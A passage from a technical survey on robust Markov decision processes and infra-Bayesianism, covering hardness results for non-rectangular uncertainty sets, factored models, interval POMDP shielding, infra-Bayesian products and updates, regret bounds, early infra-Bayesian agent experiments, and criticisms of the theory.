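Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that planning with s-rectangular sets is tractable, but that without rectangularity even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, in which the agent has no choices. A vehicle moves at random between n towns along one-way roads and earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. The transition table is unknown, but each of its columns must add to 1, as each row does. This condition links the rows and keeps the expected time between visits home to at most n steps. Income is as low as possible if the vehicle returns exactly every n steps, which requires a round trip that visits every town once. Finding the worst case therefore determines whether the map has such a round trip, and deciding that is a well-known NP-hard problem.

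Having few possible tables does not always make planning easy. Grand-Clément notes that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, even if the agent knows that one of two fully specified models is true. Planning at the junction is easy only because one visit reveals the layout.

Researchers have therefore looked for sets that keep some links and remain manageable. In an *r-rectangular* set, every row is a known blend of a few unknown distributions, called factors:

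P(s, a) = Σ u_{s,a}(i) · wᵢ, with each wᵢ chosen separately from its own set

Rows that use the same factor then share its uncertainty. But r-rectangular sets are intractable in general, and Grand-Clément shows that an optimal policy may need to change over time even with two states, two actions and one factor. These sets also cannot represent the robot's motor, because a factor specifies where the system goes next, and the same motor takes the robot to different places: from the start to the middle, and from the middle to the goal. Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu proposed another restriction, "lightning does not strike twice", in which only a limited number of states can deviate from their expected behaviour.

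A more recent option limits the total error across all rows. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the general hardness result for evaluating a policy does not apply when this total is measured with an Lp norm, a standard measure of distance. Such a limit suits a modeller who believes that the estimates cannot all be at their worst at once, but it does not represent a specific cause of error that the rows share.

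Results from 2026 show that rectangular transitions do not make every planning problem easy:

- An agent may want to minimise *regret*, the shortfall from what it could have earned had it known the true table. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that finding the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard even for (s,a)-rectangular sets.
- *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that even finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard if the transitions are (s,a)-rectangular but the unknown costs of different states are linked.
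- *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) studies long-run average reward without rectangularity, where recursive equations typically fail and the best policy may need to remember the past.

The second result is the most troubling for a modular model. If one team supplied a rectangular transition component and another supplied a cost module in which every cost depends on the price of fuel, the combined planning problem would be hard.

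### When each state variable has its own component

In the factored models from the section on learning, each state variable has its own component. For example, ten machines may each be working or broken, with each machine's next condition depending on its own current condition and those of two neighbours. The full model has 1,024 states, and each row of its table has 1,024 entries. The factored model needs eight ranges per machine, or 80 in total. Each record of a machine also helps to estimate a row that applies in many states.

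Reusing a machine's rows across states saves data, but it also breaks rectangularity. Each of a machine's eight rows applies in 128 states of the whole system, since the other seven machines can be in any condition. If the unknown chance must be the same in all 128, the rows of the full table are linked. The recursion does not enforce this link, so it lets the chance vary with the condition of machines that don't affect it.

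This can reduce precision, as with the fair coin and the Knightian coin. Suppose a lamp next to the robot is on with probability 0.5 and has no effect on the robot's movement. A bet pays 1 if the lamp is on and the robot's next move succeeds, or if the lamp is off and the move fails. The bet's expectation is exactly 0.5 if the robot's chance of success is the same whether the lamp is on or off. A recursion over the full states lets that chance depend on the lamp, so it returns [0.35, 0.65].

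Two other computational problems remain even if the modeller accepts these wider bounds. Each step involves a large number of products of extreme values, which the linear envelopes of Schnitzer and colleagues help to avoid. The recursion must also store a value for every full state, and each further machine doubles the number of states. The agent can avoid storing all these values if the total cost is a sum over machines that do not affect one another and do not compete for the same resources, as they would if all ten shared one repair crew. It can then plan for each machine separately and add the worst-case costs.

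*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) combines an exact model of how a system such as a taxiing aircraft moves with a perception component, learned from labelled data, that estimates how often the system's camera software misreads each true state. A safety filter called a shield tracks the set of beliefs about the true state that fit the readings so far. It allows an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability under every belief in that set. Because its error rates are specific to each true state, the perception component, unlike an overall error rate, stays valid when the agent changes its policy and visits different states.

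Scarbro and Mangal assumed that a different unknown table of error rates may apply at each step, rather than one table for the whole run. This gives a larger set of beliefs. The safety guarantee then covers errors that vary within the learned ranges, and the shield can update its last set of beliefs without going back over the whole history. But the version with a full guarantee was tractable only for the smaller of their test models, and a faster version based on sampling lacks that guarantee. Because the error rates may vary, the shield also cannot use a long run of consistent readings to narrow their ranges, even if the camera is as reliable as the data allow.

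## Infra-Bayesian agents and their ways of combining beliefs

Scarbro and Mangal's shield works with a model that people have built and checked in advance. An agent that builds its own model has to learn it, update it and act on it, in a world more complicated than any hypothesis it can write down. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is the main theory of such agents that starts from sets of distributions. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) presents it as a way to use imprecise probability to address *nonrealizability*, where the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses. The theory combines beliefs in several ways, most of which are independence notions from earlier sections under new names.

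### Measures with an offset

An *infradistribution* is a set H of pairs (m, b). The first entry, m, is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total weight need not be 1. The second entry, b, is a number called the *offset*, which is zero or more. The lower expectation of a quantity f is

h(f) = min over (m, b) in H of [m(f) + b]

where m(f) is the sum of f's values weighted by m. The set has to be closed and convex, and scaled so that h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. The function h contains the same information as the set, so a modeller can work with whichever is easier.

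An infradistribution is *crisp* if every pair that can affect the minimum has total weight 1 and offset 0. It is then an ordinary credal set, and h is its lower expectation. All the joint models so far have been crisp. The agent needs other weights and offsets when it updates.

### Four products

Let h₁ be a belief about X and h₂ a belief about Y. Write "λx. …" for the function that takes x to whatever follows the dot. The *direct product* is

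(h₁ × h₂)(f) = h₁(λx. h₂(λy. f(x, y)))

For crisp beliefs, this is the irrelevant product, with X irrelevant to Y. It is associative but not commutative, so combining the fair coin and the Knightian coin gives two different answers, depending on the order. The theory's explanation is that an adversary picks the distribution of Y after seeing x, from a set of distributions that does not depend on x.

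The *semidirect product* lets the menu depend on x. If K(x) is a belief about Y for each value x, then

(h ⋉ K)(f) = h(λx. K(x)(λy. f(x, y)))

This operation chains a belief with a conditional one, like the storm and road tables. With the ranges given earlier, the probability of a blocked road lies in [0.085, 0.285]. Repeating the operation builds a belief about a whole history, even an infinite one under mild conditions. Not every joint belief can be split into a belief and a conditional one. If the rows are linked, as with the robot's motor, the agent has to enlarge its set to the smallest one that can be split this way, which is rectangular.

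The *free product* requires only that the joint belief agree with h₁ about X and with h₂ about Y. For crisp beliefs, it is the same as unknown interaction. It is commutative and associative. Its lower expectation for f is the largest value of h₁(u) + h₂(v) over all bets u on X and v on Y such that u(x) + v(y) ≤ f(x, y) for every x and y.

A later addition, the *independent product*, is the intersection of two joint beliefs, which is the independent natural extension. One belief leaves X wholly unknown and requires the distribution of Y given x to lie in Y's component. The other does the same with X and Y exchanged. Under this product, the lower expectation of f(X)g(Y) is h₁(f) · h₂(g) if neither f nor g is ever negative. The theory's published factorisation theorem allows f and g to take any real values, but the coin scores from the section on joining two components are a counterexample.

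Strong independence is missing from this list, but one can build it from the theory's other operations. The construction treats the two unknown distributions p and q as variables and starts from complete ignorance about which pair from the two credal sets is the true one. The theory's *pushforward* operation passes a belief through a random process. Applying it to this state of ignorance, with a process that draws x from p and y from q, gives the strong product. Using a single unknown p for both draws gives repetition independence instead. As with Liell-Cock and Staton's names, the unknowns take their values before any chance event, so those values cannot depend on an outcome.

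| Infra-Bayesian operation | Notion for crisp beliefs | Does order matter? | Two coins in [0.4, 0.5] match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free product | Unknown interaction | No | [0, 1] |
| Direct product | One-way irrelevance | Yes | [0.45, 0.56] |
| Independent product | Epistemic independence | No | [5/11, 5/9] |
| Pushforward of an unknown pair (p, q) | Strong independence | No | [0.50, 0.52] |

The theory can express all four independence judgements, but the modeller has to choose which to use. The direct product is the easiest to compute and iterate, which makes it a tempting default for software, but it is the only one of the four that depends on order.

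### An update that keeps the agent's plan

Let L be 1 for outcomes that fit an observation and 0 for the others. Let g be what the agent gets in the outcomes that the observation has ruled out. The updated belief is

h′(f) = [h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)] / [h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)]

To update on an observation, the agent restricts the measure m in each pair (m, b) to the outcomes that fit the observation. It adds the expected value of g over the other outcomes to the offset b, then shifts and rescales the whole set. If the set contains a single distribution, this is Bayes' rule.

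The earlier bet, where a cautious agent would pay to avoid information, shows what the offset does. The bet wins 11 if the fair coin X lands heads and loses 10 if it lands tails. The other coin lands heads with chance q in [0.4, 0.6], and the agent learns that the coins landed on different sides. Suppose the agent had planned to take the bet whatever it learned, so that g is the bet's payoff when the coins match.

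| | Chance of heads on X now | Offset | Take the bet | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| q = 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.2 | −1.6 + 4.2 = 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Worst case | | | 2.6 | 0 |

Elementwise conditioning keeps the middle values of X's chance but has no offsets, so the bet's worst case is −1.6 and the agent declines it. The offset of 4.2 accounts for the fact that, if q is 0.6, the bet does well when the coins match. With this offset, the agent carries out the plan because no value of q is bad for the plan as a whole.

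The update subtracts the same number from every option's value and divides the results by the same positive number, so the agent ranks the options exactly as it would have beforehand with g fixed. It therefore never has a reason to give something up to avoid information or to commit to a choice in advance.

The agent's choice depends heavily on g, however. If a bookmaker offers the bet only when the coins differ, g is 0, the bet is worth −1.6, and the agent rightly declines. But g is also 0 if the bet is always available and the agent had planned to decline when the coins match. Declining again looks right, although taking the bet in both cases would be worth 0.5 in advance. Under this rule, the agent follows its plan whether or not the plan is good, so it has to find a good one by comparing whole plans before the evidence arrives.

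### What the offset does to modules

For a modular model, this consistency is expensive. Suppose the agent sees that the road is blocked and wants to value a ticket that pays 1 if there is a storm. Elementwise conditioning gave a storm a lower probability of 0.229. If the agent gets 0 whenever the road is clear, the infra-Bayesian update values the ticket at

0.04 / 0.085 ≈ 0.471

which is the lower probability of a storm with a blocked road, divided by the lower probability of a blocked road. If the agent gets 1 whenever the road is clear, the value is

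(0.865 − 0.715) / (1 − 0.715) ≈ 0.526

These numbers are not probabilities of a storm in the usual sense. Two agents with the same components and the same evidence will hold different updated beliefs if they had different stakes in the clear road. A weather module cannot update on its own and give every user the same result, because the right result depends on each user's payoffs.

Joining updated beliefs is also risky. After the update with g = 0, a sure gain of 1 is still worth 1, but a sure loss of 1 is worth −0.285/0.085, or about −3.35, because the agent weights gains by the lower probability of a blocked road and losses by the upper one. An even bet of 1 on a fair coin should be worth 0. But if the direct product joins the coin to this belief, with the coin listed first, the bet is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3.35, or about −1.18. If the coin is listed second, the bet is worth 0. With crisp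 components, neither order would change the value of a bet on the coin.

*C-additivity* prevents this. It requires h(c) = c for every constant c, or equivalently that every pair that matters has total weight 1, and it guarantees that the direct and free products return their components unchanged. Crisp beliefs satisfy it, but updating generally destroys it. It survived in the coin example only because every member gave the observation the same probability. Storing the evidence separately from the original components, as in the section on updating, seems right here too.

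Updating preserves some modularity. By the theory's version of the *disintegration theorem*, updating a chain h ⋉ K gives another chain, h′ ⋉ K′, where each K′(x) is K(x) updated with only the parts of L and g that concern that x. The belief about X then requires two numbers for each x, one for how strongly the evidence supports x and one for the value already secured there. This resembles message passing in a tree. The owner of the road table can update every row without the weather table, but still needs the part of g that concerns each row.

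### Regret when hypotheses are credal sets

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) ask what an agent can learn if its hypotheses are imprecise. In each of T rounds, the agent picks an action a, sees an observation o and earns a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on both. A hypothesis M assigns each action a credal set M(a) of distributions over observations. Nature may choose any distribution in M(a) each round, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict objects fairly well but people only roughly, especially since people react to the robot.

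Let V(M) be the highest expected reward per round that any action guarantees under M. The agent's regret is

T × V(M) − its total expected reward

in the worst case over all environments that obey M. Several hypotheses can be true at once, since a vague one and a detailed one may both fit. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis will, on average, do about as well as the best guarantee that any true hypothesis offers.

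Their learning method resembles a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some starting wealth. The market sets its odds so that total wealth stays constant whatever happens, and these odds are the agent's predictions. If a hypothesis is true and the odds stray far from it, its bettor gains steadily. Since no bettor can hold more than the total wealth, the odds cannot stay far from a true hypothesis for long. An extra bettor, which profits whenever the market overestimates rewards, is needed because a prediction can fit a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, if the hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from some action and the action actually yields 0.8, a prediction of 0.9 still fits the hypothesis.

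To choose actions, the agent looks for a way of randomising that does well under every hypothesis it cannot yet tell apart from its predictions. The *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient*, dec(ε), measures how much reward per round it could still be missing when predictions are accurate to within about ε. With probability of failure δ, the bound is

regret ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + A + 2Tδ, with ε = √(B/T)

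Here B bounds the total prediction error and A bounds the total overestimate of rewards. For N hypotheses, B is at most ln(2N/δ), and A grows like √T. If dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and good enough estimators exist, regret grows more slowly than T, so the agent learns. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm achieves regret of order T^q for any q below 1.

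Appel and Kosoy apply this to two families of problems. In *robust linear bandits*, where linear equations define each credal set, the regret grows like √T. It is proportional to the dimension of the hypothesis class, where Kosoy's earlier bound had the square of the dimension. For robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the regret over T episodes is at most of order

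H√(S³AT)

up to logarithmic factors. The previous best bound grew like T^(2/3). The improvement may take a long time to matter. If we put both bounds on the same reward scale and ignore constants and logarithms, the new one is smaller only once T exceeds S⁷A, which is 50 million episodes for ten states and five actions. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast one can achieve √T.

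### Do learnable parts make a learnable whole?

The bound on prediction error is encouraging for a model made of parts, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of joint hypotheses, N. Twenty components with a thousand candidate versions each give 10⁶⁰ joint hypotheses, but ln(2N/δ) is only about 143 for δ = 0.01, and each further component adds about 7. However, running the market requires one bettor for each joint hypothesis, or 10⁶⁰ in this example. The bound for decision processes does not benefit from splitting the model into components, because it depends on the number of joint states. The ten machines from the previous section count as 1,024 states.

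The coefficient dec(ε) is also a property of the whole class of joint hypotheses, and good values for the parts do not imply a good value for the whole. Low regret against each component separately can even be worthless. Suppose that in every round the agent enters two digits into a lock and earns 1 if both are right. It has two hypotheses, both true: one fixes the first digit as 7 and leaves the second open, and the other fixes the second as 3 and leaves the first open. Neither guarantees any reward, since the digit it leaves open may always be wrong, so an agent that never opens the lock has no regret against either. Together they guarantee 1 in every round, but to benefit from this the agent needs their conjunction on its list of hypotheses.

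Adding hypotheses can also destroy learnability. Suppose that under one hypothesis, pressing a button in the first round leads to the highest reward forever and not pressing it leads to the lowest, while under another hypothesis the reverse is true. An agent that is sure of either hypothesis has nothing to learn, but an agent that considers both possible cannot avoid a large regret under one of them, because its first move is irrevocable. A countable class is learnable if all its finite subclasses are, but this general result is about longer lists of hypotheses, not about joining components. No published theorem appears to derive the learnability of a joint class from that of its components under any of the four products.

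*Infra-Bayesian logic*, which began as an idea of Kosoy's, takes a step in that direction with a language for hypotheses. The language builds complicated beliefs from simple ones with operations such as "and", the intersection of two beliefs, and "or", the convex hull of their union. An agent could then favour hypotheses with short descriptions, as an ideal Bayesian learner favours short programs. A version for finite sets works. The full version, which also allows beliefs about beliefs, has no satisfactory interpretation yet, partly because "and" is not continuous. For example, the belief that a delay is exactly 5 minutes contradicts the belief that it is exactly 5.001 minutes, and the contradiction remains as the second number approaches 5, disappearing only when the two are equal.

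Kosoy has also sketched a language in which hypotheses about computations are diagrams of small machines joined by wires. Some of its descriptions are exponentially shorter than the equivalent tables. An early form treated two copies of the same subroutine as separate unknowns, a mistake that shared names prevent. The fix is to have all the machines read from one record of earlier random results, so that identical copies agree. The sketch contains an acknowledged error in one of its constructions and has no learning guarantee. Both projects address how to write down a joint hypothesis, but not how much data an agent needs to find the right one.

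### The first working agents

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. It stores only the corners of its set of pairs, which is enough because the update is linear before rescaling and so creates no new corners. With a single pair in the set, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four two-armed *bandits*, problems where each of two actions, or arms, gives a reward with its own probability.

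Their next test has two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 may change at every step, within [0.3, 0.7] for one arm and [0.4, 0.8] for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents in the comparison are each certain of one corner of the allowed region, and one of these corners favours the first arm. They are a weak baseline, since a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge.

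Another test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will leave an open box containing 1. The agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, and both boxes when it was below. The agent was given the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so this tests its decision rule rather than its learning.

In the most informative experiment, the agent chooses between two arms, one of which may be a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over the arms but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The greedy Bayesian agents pick the arm with the highest expected reward, while the Thompson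 sampling agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy, prior of 99% risky | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy, prior of 1% risky | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling, prior of 1% risky | 0.645 | 595.2 |
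| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy, prior of 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matches a Bayesian with the right prior and does far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, however, it does about a hundred times worse than the Bayesian. Its median regret there is 39.6, which equals the loss from picking the worse arm 99 times at 0.4 each time. The agent learns which arm gives the higher reward, then avoids that arm because it might be trapped.

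The size of the advantage in risky worlds depends heavily on the prior chosen for comparison. Judging from the regrets, each pull of a trapped arm loses 9.6 on average, while the better arm in a safe world gains only 0.4. A greedy Bayesian that knows which arm is better in a safe world will therefore avoid that arm once it assigns a risky world a probability above 0.4/(0.4 + 9.6) = 4 percent. The experiment shows that the infra-Bayesian agent is robust to an extreme prior, but a moderately cautious Bayesian would have been robust too.

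None of these problems has a state that carries over from one step to the next, yet the agent's regret still grows in proportion to time. Aryal and colleagues name larger hypothesis spaces and multi-step decisions as future work. Nobody has yet tested an infra-Bayesian agent whose world model consists of separately learned modules.

### Criticisms and replies

David Matolcsi studied infra-Bayesianism as a scholar in the SERI MATS training programme. In *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* (2023), he concluded that its performance guarantees were weak, though the theory might plausibly bring the problem of nonrealizability closer to a solution.

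One of Matolcsi's own examples illustrates the case for the theory. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1 and action B always gives 0, whatever the agent observes, and every hypothesis treats the observations as tosses of a coin with some bias. An agent plays B as long as the observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, then switches to A forever. Under a fair coin, it loses only 2 on average by doing this, so it has low regret against every hypothesis. But in a world where the observations always alternate, it plays B forever. Adding the infra-Bayesian hypothesis that anything may happen fixes this problem. Action A guarantees a reward of 1 under that hypothesis too, so an agent with low regret against it must play A almost always, in every world.

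The guarantee is much weaker when luck can make up for mistakes. Suppose a hypothesis guarantees a reward of 0.5 per round to an agent that does not touch a hot stove, and touching it reduces the reward by 0.2. If the rest of the world unexpectedly adds 0.3 per round, an agent that touches the stove every time still gets 0.6. It has no regret against the hypothesis, so the theorem does not rule out this behaviour, even after the agent has learned that the stove always burns. In a modular agent, unexpected reward in one module could offset poor decisions in another.

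Kosoy replied that a natural algorithm would follow the best policy of some hypothesis that still looks plausible, so it would touch the stove only if such a hypothesis gave it a reason to. A rich enough set of hypotheses may always include one, such as the hypothesis that touching the stove affects the weather, and some exploration is then unavoidable. Kosoy also looked for a stronger requirement to rule the behaviour out. It is impossible to require optimal behaviour under every true hypothesis, because a vague true hypothesis and a more detailed one may share no optimal policy. Matolcsi accepted that the problem might be unavoidable but still considered it real. Kosoy's claim about likely algorithms is reasonable, but Kosoy thereby concedes that the regret bound alone does not provide the assurance.

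Other readers have objected to planning for the worst case at all. A person might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody chooses policies by how well they do in that event. Defenders answer that hypotheses under which the agent is doomed whatever it does don't affect the comparison between policies. This is true if the agent gives such a hypothesis a prior weight, because the hypothesis then lowers every policy's value by the same amount. But if doom is one of the possibilities inside a single credal set, every policy has nearly the same terrible worst case, and trivial differences between ways of being doomed decide the choice. One critic predicted that an agent in this position, facing a possible meteor strike, would spend its time on tearful goodbyes. The modeller therefore has to decide which uncertainties get weights and which stay Knightian, and the trap experiment shows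 how much can depend on that decision.

A separate objection concerns *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, an extension in which the agent cares about which computations the universe runs. Its *monotonicity principle* makes the agent act as if no event had negative value, so the agent cannot treat the existence of suffering as worse than nothing. Matolcsi suspects that this reflects a deeper problem in infra-Bayesianism itself. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) later proposed a version without the principle. The objection does not apply to the products and regret bounds above, because they do not use physicalism.

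Matolcsi also doubts that the first dangerous AI systems will be coherent enough for the theory to describe them. Kosoy guesses that real systems will approximate infra-Bayesian agents well enough for the theory to offer useful insights.
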